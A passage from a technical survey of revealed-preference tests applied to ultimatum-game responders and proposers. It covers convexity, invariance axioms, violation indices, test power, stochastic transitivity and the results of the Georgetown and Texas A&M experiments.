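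This argument is useful because Castillo and colleagues prove the "if" half with Demuynck's convex closure, and Quah and Tang point out that Demuynck's condition characterises a stronger property than convexity. Under the stronger property, if several options are all at least as good as y and one is strictly better, then any average that gives weight to each of them is strictly better than y. Convexity allows the average to tie with y. If Dan had accepted (12, 36), the ranking by levels would put (4, 40) at level 2 but tie (0, 0) with (2, 20), which is the average of (4, 40) and (0, 0). That ranking would be convex but lack the stronger property. In general, Demuynck's condition is sufficient but not necessary for a convex preference.

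Proposition 3 survives because the direct proof doesn't use that closure. For responders, even the stronger property excludes no further records. If a record passes, a straight line separates each rejected offer from K₁. Let hⱼ be a linear function, with a constant term, that is positive on K₁ and negative at rejected offer j. Then define

u(own, other) = min{own + other, h₁, h₂, …}.

This is zero at (0, 0), positive at every accepted offer and negative at every rejected one. It never falls along a move that D allows. If hⱼ fell along such a move, it would eventually turn negative, because K₁ contains A, where the move can continue forever. The minimum of such functions is continuous and concave, and concavity guarantees the stronger property.

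### How much convexity excludes

In Afriat's setting, requiring convexity doesn't make the test any stricter, because any purchases that satisfy GARP also fit a convex preference. Quah and Tang attribute this to the shape of the budgets. When the budget is linear, the baskets that a purchase doesn't reveal to be worse than the basket bought form a convex set. But when Dan rejects (12, 36), he reveals only that allocation to be worse than (0, 0). The remaining allocations don't form a convex set, because (12, 36) lies between some of them.

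The effect of adding convexity also depends on the dominance order. Quah and Tang reanalysed an experiment in which 103 people faced 37 pairs of lotteries and chose how to mix the two in each pair, and they treated these choices as weak comparisons. If preferences only had to favour better chances of reaching every prize level, 100 people passed, and the same 100 passed with convexity added. If preferences also had to show aversion to risk, 20 passed without convexity and 19 with it. Allowing one choice per person to be dropped widened this gap, with 46 passing without convexity and 34 with it.

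Requiring convexity can also rule out a continuous preference when choices give only weak comparisons. Quah and Tang give an example of two purchases from non-linear budgets that fit a convex and increasing preference, but none that is also continuous.

### Hidden cycles

Some properties require a ranking to stay the same when both options change in the same way. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (Caradonna and Chambers, 2025) calls these invariance axioms. Formally, x ⪰ y must hold exactly when f(x) ⪰ f(y), for every transformation f in some family.

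Their first example concerns a person who will receive either a pair of socks or a bottle of wine after some number of days. The person makes three choices:

- wine today over socks today
- socks in 1 day over wine in 2 days
- socks in 2 days over wine in 1 day

No option appears twice, so there is no cycle. But suppose the preference must be stationary, meaning that delaying both rewards by the same time never changes their ranking. The first choice then has what Caradonna and Chambers call knock-on effects, since the person must also prefer wine to socks when both arrive in 1 day, or both in 2 days. Writing the delay in brackets, these close a cycle:

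wine (1) ≻ socks (1) ≻ wine (2) ≻ socks (2) ≻ wine (1)

The observer can find such hidden cycles by applying every transformation to every comparison before looking for cycles. In an earlier version of the paper, *Revealed Invariant Preference*, Caradonna and Chambers (2024) prove that this test is exact if the transformations commute, meaning that applying two of them in either order gives the same result. Delays commute, because waiting two days and then three is the same as waiting three and then two.

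### Sequential closures

Freer and Martinelli use a sequential closure, which works like the transitive closure except that it also allows a step in a chain if some transformation from the family turns that step into a comparison in the relation. The family must contain the identity transformation, which changes nothing, as well as the inverse of each member and the composition of any two members. If it contains only the identity, the sequential closure is the transitive closure.

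| Property | Change to both options that preserves their ranking |
|---|---|
| Homotheticity | Multiply all amounts by the same positive number |
| Quasilinearity | Add the same amount of one particular good |
| Independence | Mix with the same third lottery, in the same proportions |

**Homotheticity** is very restrictive for responders. Multiplying (0, 0) by any number leaves it unchanged, so a responder who accepts an offer must also accept every scaled-up or scaled-down version of it. Quasi-monotonicity then requires the responder to accept any offer in which the ratio of the responder's payoff to the proposer's is at least as high. If all offers give both players a positive payoff, a record fits exactly when every rejected offer has a ratio below 1 and below that of every accepted offer.

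Fehr and Schmidt's formula with β = 0 fits every such record. If c is less than 1 and lies between the ratios of the rejected offers and those of the accepted ones, then α = c/(1 − c) works. Ana's consistent answers are such a record, since her rejected offer has a ratio of 0.2 and her lowest accepted ratio is 0.5. Dan accepted a ratio of 0.1 and rejected one of 1/3, so no homothetic and quasi-monotone preference fits his answers.

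**Quasilinearity** in the responder's own money excludes nothing that the ordinary test allows. Let s(b) be the lowest lead among (0, 0) and the accepted offers that give the proposer at most b. If a record passes the ordinary test, the utility

u(a, b) = (a − b) − s(b) + ε for b > 0, with u(a, 0) = a,

fits it for a small enough positive ε. Every accepted offer has a lead of at least s(b), and every rejected one has a lower lead. The utility is the responder's own payoff minus an amount that depends only on the proposer's, so adding the same sum to the responder's payoff in two allocations never changes their ranking. It is quasi-monotone because s never rises. For Dan, it values (12, 36) at −6 + ε.

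**Independence** applies to lotteries. Suppose someone prefers 30 dollars for certain to an 80% chance of 40 dollars, but prefers a 20% chance of 40 dollars to a 25% chance of 30. Mixing each option in the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing produces the second pair, so the two choices violate independence. Checking the transitive closure would not reveal the violation, because the four lotteries are all different.

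### When completeness matters

According to Freer and Martinelli's 2018 theorem, a complete preference with the required property exists if and only if the sequential closure never reverses a strict comparison. Caradonna and Chambers have an example that this condition would let through, although no such preference exists. It concerns endless streams of fruit, one piece per day. Stationarity now means that putting the same fruit at the front of two streams doesn't change their ranking. For two unrelated streams x and y, a person chooses:

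- apple then x over banana then y
- banana then x over apple then y
- cherries then y over dragonfruit then x
- dragonfruit then y over cherries then x

Adding more fruit at the front of both sides never links these choices, so the closure contains no cycle. But a complete preference has to rank x against y. If y ⪰ x, the first two choices give

apple, x ≻ banana, y ⪰ banana, x ≻ apple, y ⪰ apple, x.

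If x ⪰ y, the last two choices give a similar cycle. A stationary relation that leaves x and y unranked fits all four choices, but no complete stationary relation does. Unlike in the test for quasi-monotone preferences, completeness rules out a record of choices here, because adding an apple and then a banana to the front of a stream gives a different stream from adding them in the opposite order.

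In *An Algebraic Approach to Revealed Preference*, a later version of the same work, Freer and Martinelli (2021) make a narrower claim. Their proof that a complete and transitive preference exists covers only families of transformations with a suitable order, such as multiplication by larger and larger numbers, and data that meet certain regularity conditions.

Caradonna and Chambers instead give a test for any family. It records sets of comparisons that can't hold together, then combines these sets to derive new ones. In the fruit example, the first two choices rule out y ⪰ x and the last two rule out x ⪰ y, so a complete preference has no way to rank x and y. The method adapts a technique from automated theorem proving, and Caradonna and Chambers acknowledge that it may be difficult to apply in practice.

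Single crossing differences raises the same difficulty. It concerns a person who chooses a number, such as how many umbrellas to stock in a shop, given a numerical parameter, such as the chance of rain. In the strict version, if a higher choice is at least as good as a lower one at some parameter value, it must be strictly better at every higher value. The best choice from any menu then never falls as the parameter rises.

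A natural test takes the transitive closure at each parameter value, uses single crossing to carry comparisons over to the other values, looks for cycles, and repeats until nothing changes. In *A counterexample on the completion of preferences with single crossing differences*, Kukushkin, Quah and Shirai (2016) constructed a record that passes this test but fits no complete preference with single crossing differences. The record has 20 choices between pairs of numbers, 12 at parameter value 0 and 8 at value 1, all read as weak comparisons. Neither the record nor its closure ranks 1 against −1 at value 0. A complete preference must rank them, but no complete preference with either ranking both fits the record and has single crossing differences.

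1. At value 0, the choices include 3 ⪰ 1 and −1 ⪰ 2, so 3 ⪰ 2. They also include 5 ⪰ 1 and −1 ⪰ 4, so 5 ⪰ 4.
2. By single crossing, 3 ≻ 2 and 5 ≻ 4 at value 1.
3. At value 1, the choices include 6 ⪰ 3 and 2 ⪰ 7, so 6 ≻ 7. They also include 8 ⪰ 5 and 4 ⪰ 9, so 8 ≻ 9.
4. In both cases the lower number is better at value 1, so by single crossing it is also better at value 0.
5. At value 0, the choices include 9 ⪰ 6 and 7 ⪰ 8, which closes the cycle 9 ⪰ 6 ≻ 7 ⪰ 8 ≻ 9.

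The opposite ranking, −1 ⪰ 1, leads through the negative numbers to the cycle −6 ⪰ −9 ≻ −8 ⪰ −7 ≻ −6.

In the first step of the proof of Szpilrajn's theorem, an unranked pair can be ranked either way. That step therefore has no counterpart here. But Quah and Tang prove that, under convexity, at least one way of ranking such a pair preserves the separating property.

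## Measuring violations, power and random error

A single mistake can make a record fail. *Testing for Rationality* (Dean 2015) starts from the observation that people almost always violate exact conditions of this kind in real data, so calling everyone who fails irrational is not very informative. A pass can be equally uninformative if almost any answers would have passed. An observer therefore needs to know how far a failing record is from passing and how easily random answers pass.

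### Counting conflicts

Suppose Finn answers seven offers:

- He accepts (2, 20), (9, 12) and (12, 28).
- He rejects (6, 22), (10, 26), (15, 30) and (11, 10).

He should have accepted (11, 10), which gives him more than the proposer. D also ranks the other three rejected offers above (2, 20), and it ranks (15, 30) above (12, 28). That makes five conflicts, counting the one between (11, 10) and (0, 0).

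Other ways of counting violations give different numbers. Counting the choices that the closure reverses gives six of Finn's seven, all except his acceptance of (9, 12). Counting only the rejected offers that conflict with anything gives four. Castillo and colleagues seem to count the last way, since their coin-flipping responders average 58.6 violations of the convexity test, and someone who flips a coin for 117 offers rejects 58.5 on average.

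The number of cycles is 13. D ranks (15, 30), (12, 28), (10, 26), (6, 22) and (2, 20) in that order, so a cycle from (15, 30) to (2, 20) can include or skip each of the three offers between them. Most of the 13 cycles repeat the same few contradictions with more offers in between. The number of cycles can grow exponentially in larger records.

All these counts are also too sensitive to a single answer. If Finn had rejected (2, 20), he would have two conflicts instead of five. Dean makes the same objection to counting reversed choices, with an example in which adding one bad choice to a consistent record gives it the worst possible score.

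### The fewest choices to drop

Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985 to find the largest part of a record that is consistent. Their index is the share of choices in that part, so the rest is the smallest share that the observer has to drop. For accept-or-reject choices, an observer can compute it exactly:

1. Drop every rejected offer in A. Each conflicts with (0, 0), and no other deletion can remove that conflict.
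2. Draw a line between each remaining rejected offer and every accepted offer that D ranks at or below it. By Proposition 2, the answers that are left pass exactly when no line joins two of them. The task is therefore to find the fewest offers that touch every line, which is a minimum vertex cover.
3. Pair off as many offers as possible along the lines, using each offer at most once. This is a maximum matching. Each pair requires at least one deletion, so the number of pairs is a lower bound. Dénes Kőnig proved in 1931 that the bound is always exact when, as here, every line runs between two separate groups.

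For Finn, the first step drops (11, 10) and leaves four lines. If the observer first pairs (2, 20) with (15, 30), then (12, 28) has no partner, because it conflicts only with (15, 30). Pairing (2, 20) with (6, 22) instead lets (12, 28) pair with (15, 30). With two pairs, the observer must drop at least two more answers. Dropping (2, 20) and either (12, 28) or (15, 30) is enough. In total, the observer drops three of Finn's seven answers, so Finn's index is 4/7.

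Both solutions include (2, 20), so it is the most likely error, but we can't tell from the record whether the other error was (12, 28) or (15, 30).

Repeating this re-pairing enlarges the matching. With 117 answers, the smaller group has at most 58 offers and there are at most 3,422 lines, so the search takes about 200,000 steps.

Reversing the same three answers would also make Finn's record pass. The number of answers to drop therefore equals the number of points that the best monotone classifier misclassifies, once the offers in A have been handled. Tao notes that finding such a classifier takes polynomial time when all the labels are known.

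### Why other records are harder

For other records, a graph of conflicting pairs may not be enough. Cara's three choices conflict only when taken together, so the graph would show no conflict between them.

If the options are different splits of a fixed sum, D ranks no two of them, and a record can contain any pattern of arrows. The observer then has to find the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. This is the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

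Budget data show the same divide. *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* (2015) proves that the index can be computed in polynomial time with two goods, where every shortest contradiction involves two purchases. With more goods, the problem is NP-hard. The index can be hard to compute even when the yes-or-no test is easy. *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (2026) gives a fast exact test of whether one ideal point explains a person's survey answers, and proves that the corresponding index is hard to compute.

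In practice, observers use integer programming. For a record with k options, give each option a level φ between 0 and 1, and let xₜ be 1 if the observer keeps choice t and 0 otherwise. Then maximise the number of choices kept, subject to

- φ(x) ≥ φ(y) whenever x D y, and
- φ(chosen) − φ(refused) ≥ (1 + 1/k)xₜ − 1 for every choice t.

If the observer keeps a choice, the second condition requires the chosen option to be at least 1/k above the refused one. If the observer drops the choice, the condition only requires the difference to be at least −1, which is always true.

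*Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (He and Hu, 2026) develops a program of this form for budgets and extends it to finite menus. It needs only one yes-or-no variable per purchase, while the previous best method, by Demuynck and Rehbeck, needs one for every pair of purchases. For simulated shoppers who made modest errors, the new program solved all 40 cases with 1,000 purchases, in 86 seconds on average. The older program solved none of them within an hour. In a smaller case, rounding led the older program to keep 487 purchases that still violated GARP, when the true maximum was 486. When purchases were purely random, neither program finished within an hour with five goods and 500 or more purchases.

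### Small and large violations

The index doesn't measure how serious a conflict is. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) shows that the index is also discontinuous. If (15, 30) had given the proposer one cent less than 28 dollars, it would no longer have conflicted with (12, 28), and removing two of Finn's answers instead of three would have been enough.

Afriat's efficiency index is the usual measure of how serious violations are in budget data. It is the largest fraction, or the limit of the fractions, to which every budget can be reduced so that no contradiction remains. The shopper who twice spent 9 dollars when the other basket cost 6 scores 2/3, because with less than 6 dollars she could not have afforded the other basket, and neither purchase would reveal anything about it.

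A responder has no budget to shrink. Even if an observer invented prices for the two payoffs, rejecting an offer would mean buying (0, 0), which costs nothing. No offer is affordable on a budget of zero, so a rejection would not reveal a preference for (0, 0) over the offer, and every responder would get a perfect score. Castillo and colleagues therefore use the index only for proposers, who choose from budget lines. More generally, Cosaert and Demuynck (2013) find in *Revealed preference theory for finite choice sets* that the test on linear budgets is the same whether utility is assumed to be weakly monotone, strongly monotone or concave, but that each assumption leads to a different test on finite menus.

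The index has faults even for choices from budgets. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that it can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a basket costs exactly as much as the budget allows. Dean adds that a single bad purchase can reduce it to zero, while further violations of the same size or smaller leave it unchanged.

The observer can measure responders' violations in dollars by counting a conflict only if the rejected offer would have given the responder at least m dollars more than the accepted offer, or than (0, 0). Finn's conflicts involve 3, 4, 8, 11 and 13 dollars, so they all disappear only when m exceeds 13. That threshold depends only on his largest conflict, so computing the fewest answers to drop for several values of m is more informative. With m = 5, the observer must drop two of Finn's answers, (11, 10) and (2, 20).

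### How easily random answers pass

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects choices generated by a specified non-optimising rule. It depends on the rule and on the offers.

Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 to measure a test's power against a chooser who picks uniformly at random from every menu. For a responder, this means flipping a coin for each offer. On Dan's eight offers, 80 of the 256 possible patterns pass, so the power, which is the chance that random choices fail the test, is 69%. In the 24-dollar game with tripled transfers, the power is 99.9%.

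Few people answer by flipping coins, however. A more demanding comparison draws each answer from the observed distribution, so that an artificial responder accepts an offer with the same probability as the real ones. Suppose that 99% of people accept (18, 18), 90% accept (20, 40), 80% accept (12, 36) and 50% accept (4, 40). An artificial responder passes by accepting (18, 18) and either accepting (20, 40) or rejecting both offers below it. The probability is

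0.99 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.90.

The same eight offers now have a power of only 10%. Castillo and colleagues use both kinds of chooser, as well as versions of each that follow a cutoff within every game.

The test has no power against someone who accepts every offer, whichever offers are chosen. A record fails only if it contains a rejected offer, so this person always passes both this test and the convexity test. The answers could come from someone who wants as much money as possible or from someone who ticks "accept" without reading. In the experiment, 31 of the 83 subjects accepted everything.

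An observer can judge how much a person's pass means by randomly shuffling that person's answers among the offers. Dan accepted four offers and rejected four. Those answers can be arranged in 70 ways, of which 19 pass, so a random shuffle would fail 73% of the time. If someone who passes has accepted every offer, no shuffle fails, because shuffling leaves the answers unchanged.

Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success accounts for how hard a test is to pass. It is the share of people who fit a theory minus the share of possible behaviour that the theory allows. If 80% of people passed on Dan's offers, quasi-monotonicity would score 0.80 − 0.31 = 0.49. If everyone accepted everything, it would score 0.69, although nobody's answers could have revealed an inconsistency. In that case, the theory that people simply want more money would score 0.996, because it allows only one pattern.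 The measure is most useful for comparing theories on the same data. For example, Cosaert and Demuynck applied it to two experiments with children and found that weakly monotone utility predicted better than strongly monotone utility.

All these calculations require the observer to name an alternative rule. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, instead guarantee power against every shopper whose demand is at least a given distance from rational demand. Their result requires random budgets and a known limit on how quickly demand changes with prices and income. They present it as a result about what is possible, because that limit is hard to know. The result doesn't apply directly to responders, because their answers jump from "reject" to "accept".

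A comparable guarantee exists for yes-or-no answers. Tao describes a method by Fischer and colleagues that uses only some of the labels of n points. It always passes a monotone set, and it rejects with probability at least 2/3 if at least a share ξ of the labels would have to change to make the set monotone. It needs on the order of √(n/ξ) labels. For responders, this would cover conflicts between answers, and the observer would check the offers in A separately.

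### Mistakes at a fixed rate

A person with a stable preference can still press the wrong button. Dembo (2019), in *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data*, models this by assuming that each observed choice is an error with probability π and the true choice otherwise. If π is above zero, the probability that a record of choices passes the test approaches zero as the record grows. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of giving 117 answers without an error is 31%, and with a rate of 5% it is 0.2%.

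Dembo shows that the Houtman–Maks index underestimates the error rate. Removing all the mistakes leaves a consistent record, so the smallest number of answers that must be dropped cannot exceed the number of mistakes. It is often lower, since a mistake may not conflict with anything. If Dan rejected (7, 25) by accident, for example, he would still pass. Dembo therefore estimates π from the pattern of conflicts between pairs of choices, using further assumptions about how errors are distributed. For most of the 47 people in an experiment on risky investments, the estimates were between 5% and 14.5%.

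The index still gives a cautious test. Someone with an independent 5% chance of slipping on each of 117 answers makes more than ten mistakes only about 3% of the time. So if an observer has to drop more than ten answers, a stable quasi-monotone preference with a slip rate of 5% or less is an unlikely explanation. Having to drop ten or fewer doesn't show that the slip rate is low.

### Repeated choices

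If a person faces the same menu many times, the observer can estimate how often each option wins. Let P(x, y) be the probability of choosing x over y. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) sets out the standard conditions. Suppose that P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least 1/2:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(x, z) to be at least 1/2.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(x, z) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two.

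For responders, the comparisons between offers must again come from D. Assume that P(x, y) is at least 1/2 whenever x D y. Weak stochastic transitivity then means that if Ana accepts (8, 14) at least half the time, she must also accept (10, 14) at least half the time. Under the strong version, her acceptance rate cannot fall as offers rise in D. If she accepts (8, 14) with probability 0.9 and (10, 14) with probability 0.6, she satisfies the weak version but not the strong one.

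Sampling error makes such differences hard to detect. Suppose Ana accepted (8, 14) nine times out of ten and (10, 14) six times out of ten. If her true acceptance rates were equal, a gap at least this large in this direction would still occur about 15% of the time.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected to using weak stochastic transitivity as a test of transitive preferences. Suppose a person's ranking varies, and is x ≻ y ≻ z, y ≻ z ≻ x or z ≻ x ≻ y, each a third of the time. The ranking is always transitive, yet x beats y, y beats z and z beats x with probability 2/3 each. They proposed testing whether the choice probabilities could come from a mixture of transitive rankings, which for three options requires

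P(x, y) + P(y, z) + P(z, x) ≤ 2

and the same inequality for the opposite cycle. They concluded that many data sets that researchers had cited as evidence of intransitivity fit such a mixture.

Michael Birnbaum replied that overall proportions can hide intransitive behaviour, and that the statistical analysis assumes a person's repeated answers are independent. For instance, someone who follows the cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x half the time and the reverse cycle otherwise is never transitive, but chooses each option in a pair with probability 1/2, which satisfies the inequalities. Birnbaum recommended looking at whole patterns of answers and modelling errors separately from changes in preference.

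Under the mixture condition for responders, acceptance rates fit a varying quasi-monotone preference exactly when they are 1 for offers in A and never fall as offers rise in D. A responder with a fixed preference of this kind who accepts an offer in D also accepts every higher offer in D, so mixing such preferences can't make the rates fall. Conversely, if the rates meet both requirements, we can draw a number between 0 and 1 uniformly at random and accept every offer whose rate is at least that high. Each draw gives a consistent set of answers, and over many draws the share that accept each offer approaches its acceptance rate.

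Birnbaum's objection applies here too. Ana might accept (8, 14) in half of her sessions and (10, 14) in the other half. Her acceptance rates would fit a mixture, even though half of her sessions would contain a contradiction.

Failing to reject transitivity is not enough to show that choices are transitive, since tests on small samples have little power. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead takes a violation of weak stochastic transitivity as the null hypothesis, so rejecting it supports transitivity. The test measures how poorly the data fit the closest choice probabilities that violate weak stochastic transitivity. The chance of wrongly declaring transitivity approaches the chosen significance level as the number of comparisons per pair increases, however many options there are.

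The test requires considerable evidence. Suppose a person compares each pair among x, y and z 100 times and chooses x over y, y over z and x over z 60 times each. The statistic is 4.03, just below the critical value of 4.23 for the 5% level. If each count is 61 instead, the statistic is 4.88, which is enough to declare transitivity. The method needs repeated comparisons of every pair, so it suits choices like Ben's but not responders'. For comparisons that also record how much better one option is, *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) develops cycle tests that have more power than the classical Kendall–Smith test when the number of options is fixed.

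### Differences too small to notice

People may choose inconsistently because they fail to notice small differences, such as one grain of sugar in coffee, rather than because they slip or change their minds. In *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, Dziewulski (2022) lets a person choose an option whenever no other on the menu is better by more than some threshold. Choosing x then reveals a strict preference for x over y only if the menu contained something noticeably better than y. Choices fit this model exactly when these strict comparisons contain no cycle. Dziewulski also shows that a version with proportional thresholds is closely related to Afriat's index.

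This weaker test excludes very little when applied to responders. Suppose one offer is noticeably better than another if D ranks it higher and it gives the responder at least 2 dollars more. Rejecting an offer then reveals only that (0, 0) is better than everything noticeably worse than that offer. The only possible contradiction is rejecting an offer noticeably better than (0, 0). Ana's five answers therefore pass, and Finn's only contradiction is his rejection of (11, 10). He might value (2, 20) slightly less than (0, 0) and accept it because he can't tell the difference.

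### Which measure to use

| Purpose | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Grade one responder's failure | Fewest answers to drop | Understates the number of mistakes |
| Separate small conflicts from large ones | Fewest answers to drop at several dollar margins | The margins are the observer's choice |
| Judge a set of offers before an experiment | Power against coin flips and against plausible acceptance rates | Depends on the rule |
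| Judge one responder's pass | Share of shuffled answers that fail | Always zero for someone who accepts everything |
| Compare theories on the same data | Selten's predictive success | Says little about any one person |
| Grade choices from budgets | Afriat's index with the Houtman–Maks index | The second can be slow to compute |
| Allow for changing preferences | Acceptance rates over repeated offers | Can hide contradictions within a session |
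| Show that choices are transitive | Toyoda's test | Needs many comparisons of every pair |

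## What the ultimatum-game experiments found

Castillo and colleagues ran their main experiment at Georgetown University with 88 students from undergraduate economics courses. Two acted as monitors, checking that the experimenters followed the stated procedure, and three left answers blank. The results cover the other 83.

Each student filled in paper forms for the nine games, which differed in the proposer's starting sum and in what it cost the proposer to give the responder a dollar. In each game, students first chose one of the 13 offers as proposer, then accepted or rejected each of the 13 as responder. They learned their role only after handing in the forms. The experimenters then paired proposers with responders at random, drew one game for each pair and paid both students according to their answers in that game.

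| Starting sum | Cost of giving 1 dollar | Average offer | Responders who rejected the lowest offer | Average of the highest amounts they rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $0.20 | $10.63 | 47% | $8.53 |
| $24 | $0.33 | $13.88 | 46% | $11.13 |
| $24 | $0.50 | $10.72 | 45% | $10.11 |
| $36 | $1 | $10.75 | 52% | $8.21 |
| $48 | $1 | $13.23 | 52% | $10.09 |
| $60 | $1 | $16.17 | 57% | $11.28 |
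| $48 | $2 | $8.61 | 53% | $7.54 |
| $72 | $3 | $9.05 | 51% | $7.95 |
| $60 | $5 | $5.14 | 59% | $4.76 |

Every game includes one equal split. Of the 117 offers, 54 give the responder less than the proposer, 9 give both the same and 54 give the responder more. A quasi-monotone responder must accept the equal and favourable offers, and is free to reject only the 54 unfavourable ones.

### Responders

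Of the 83 students, 54 (65%) had no violations and 75 (90%) had at most five, less than 5% of their answers. But 31 students could not have any violations because they accepted every offer. Among the 52 who rejected at least one offer, 23 (44%) had no violations and 44 (85%) had at most five.

A few students made most of the violations. The average was 2.37 per student, or about 197 in total. The 21 students with one to five violations made 49 of them, so the eight with more than five made about 148, or more than 18 each.

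Castillo and colleagues compared these numbers with those of artificial responders who each followed one of four random rules. At least 99.6% of the artificial responders failed the test under each rule. The table shows the average number of violations. The last row divides all the students' violations among the 52 who rejected something.

| Responders | Violations of the ordinary test | Violations of the convexity test |
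|---|---|---|
| Coin flip for each offer | 47.1 | 58.6 |
| Random cutoff in each game | 34.2 | 62.6 |
| Observed acceptance rate for each offer | 7.1 | 16.3 |
| Cutoffs drawn from the observed ones | 8.2 | 24.0 |
| All 83 students | 2.4 | 16.1 |
| The 52 students who rejected something | 3.8 | 25.7 |

The third rule gives the most informative comparison because the artificial responders that followed it rejected as many offers on average as the students did. They made three times as many violations as the students overall, and almost twice as many as the 52 students who rejected at least one offer. So the students' rejections were much more consistent than chance would explain, even though most of the 52 failed the exact test.

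Passing is weaker evidence when someone rejected very few offers. Eleven of the 52 rejected fewer than nine. Someone who rejected only the lowest offer in each game would always pass, because none of those nine offers dominates any of the other 108. That person might have a stable preference or might just be crossing out the first line on every sheet.

### Convexity

Only the 31 students who accepted every offer passed the convexity test. The other 52 each rejected at least one offer, and 45 of them had at least six violations.

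Castillo and colleagues say that the artificial responders made significantly more violations than the students on both tests. This isn't true of the third rule on the convexity test, where it averaged 16.3 violations and the students averaged 16.1. The students' answers give no evidence of convex preferences over allocations.

However, a responder can fail this test without behaving erratically. Someone who refuses only the lowest offer in each game has six violations. A convex responder who accepts (1, 55) in the last game must also accept (1, 35), (2.5, 11.5) and four of the other lowest offers, because each gives the proposer less than 55 dollars and the responder a larger share.

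An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *What Do Bargainers' Preferences Look Like?*, Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie (2003) let responders shrink an offer as well as accept or reject it. The proposer chose how to split each dollar, and the responder chose how many of 12 dollars to divide at that rate. A responder offered 20 cents of each dollar could divide all 12 dollars for payoffs of (2.40, 9.60), with the responder's payoff first, divide only 5 dollars for (1, 4), or leave both with nothing. Someone who picks (1, 4) prefers a weighted average of (2.40, 9.60) and (0, 0) to either of them, as can happen with a strictly convex preference.

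Andreoni's slides on the study report that, of the 56 responders who could shrink offers, 26 always divided the full 12 dollars, seven divided either all of it or none, and 23 sometimes chose an amount in between. Andreoni and coauthors concluded that bargainers' preferences are convex and regular but not always monotone. Regular means that responders don't shrink an offer more when it is closer to their favourite one.

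The two experiments tested convexity differently. In the shrinking game, every offer came from the same 12 dollars at the same price. Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie (2005), in *Revealing Preferences for Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, acknowledge that almost any set of responses in such a game fits some convex preference that isn't monotone, so they added regularity. The Georgetown students were also orderly within each game, with 78 of the 83 rejecting everything below some cutoff and accepting everything above it. Most of their violations of convexity appeared in comparisons between games with different sums and prices, which the earlier experiment didn't make.

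### Proposers

A proposer's offer is a gamble on acceptance. Without any restriction on what proposers believe about their chances, an observer could explain almost any series of offers. Castillo and colleagues assume that:

- proposers have strictly quasi-monotone preferences, and prefer a higher chance of a good outcome to a lower one;
- proposers know that responders have quasi-monotone preferences;
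- if every such responder would rank one allocation at least as high as another, proposers consider it at least as likely to be accepted.

Proposers needn't know anything else about responders, and their beliefs needn't be accurate. This requirement is much weaker than equilibrium, in which everyone correctly anticipates what the others will do.

GARP follows from Afriat's theorem if the proposer can always do better with some nearby allocation. When the proposer would rather make an offer than get nothing, adding a dollar to both payoffs improves the gamble. The proposer strictly prefers the new allocation and expects it to be at least as likely to be accepted, because every quasi-monotone responder likes it at least as much. When the proposer would rather get nothing, taking a dollar from both payoffs improves the gamble instead. The argument requires some chance of acceptance, because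 an offer that is certain to be rejected pays nothing whatever its terms.

Of the 83 proposers, 69 (83%) satisfied GARP. Nine of the other 14 violated it only by an arbitrarily small amount, which rounding offers to whole dollars could explain. The remaining five clearly violated it, and cutting their budgets by no more than 20% would remove the contradictions. Offers chosen at random would violate GARP 90% of the time, and offers drawn at random from those the students actually made would violate it 81% of the time.

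These results support the assumptions but don't confirm each one. For example, someone who wants both players to gain equally would also satisfy GARP but might not be quasi-monotone as a responder.

Castillo and colleagues report that 70% of consistent proposers were also consistent responders, compared with 43% of inconsistent proposers (p = 0.07). Most of this difference comes from the 31 students who accepted every offer, 30 of whom also satisfied GARP as proposers. Among the other 52 students, 18 of the 39 consistent proposers (46%) and 5 of the 13 inconsistent ones (38%) were consistent responders. With so few people, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

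### What proposers believed

While the experimenters worked out the payments, students estimated how likely a responder was to reject each of 16 offers, choosing from five bands: 0%, 1–30%, 31–70%, 71–99% and 100%. Their beliefs fit a population of quasi-monotone responders if the estimated chance of rejection never rises as offers rise in D and, for offers in A, never exceeds what quasi-monotonicity permits when ties are allowed.

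Because of this allowance for ties, it doesn't count against a student to think that some responders reject equal splits. For each equal split, between 28% and 31% of students thought it might be rejected, although no responder who passes the ordinary test would reject one.

By this standard, 67 of the 83 students (81%) had consistent beliefs. At least 91% of artificial students with random beliefs failed. Only 10 students had beliefs that fit a population of convex responders, and five of those gave the same answer for every offer.

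The beliefs were also fairly accurate. With each band taken at its midpoint, students expected about 60% of responders to reject (1, 59) and 52% to reject (3, 23). The actual rejection rates were 57% and 46%.

### The Texas A&M replication

Castillo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 people at Texas A&M University, who made larger offers and rejected more of them than the Georgetown students had. When giving a dollar cost a dollar, offers averaged 41% to 44% of the starting sum at Texas A&M and 27% to 30% at Georgetown. The Texas A&M offers were more typical, as they were close to the 41.5% that Schank and Miller report from meta-analyses.

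The group of 40 was also less consistent than the group at the other university. As responders, 18 of the 40 (45%) had no violations and 31 (78%) had at most five. Across both universities, 72 of 123 people (59%) had no violations and 106 (86%) had at most five. As proposers, 34 of the 40 satisfied GARP, and four more violated it only by an arbitrarily small amount.

Eight people passed the convexity test. If they accepted every offer, as their counterparts at Georgetown did, only 10 of the other 32 (31%) passed the ordinary test. But the published summary of the choices lists everyone as rejecting the lowest offer in every game, which would make the pass rate 18 of 40 (45%). The summary also gives one of these shares as 100.9%, which is impossible, so it can't establish which pass rate is right.

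This time, people could win 10 dollars for stating their beliefs accurately. Each person gave an exact percentage chance of rejection for each of 12 offers, and under the payment rule an honest answer gave the best chance of winning. Someone who thought an offer had a 50% chance of being rejected would win with probability 75% by saying so, but only 50% by answering 0 or 100.

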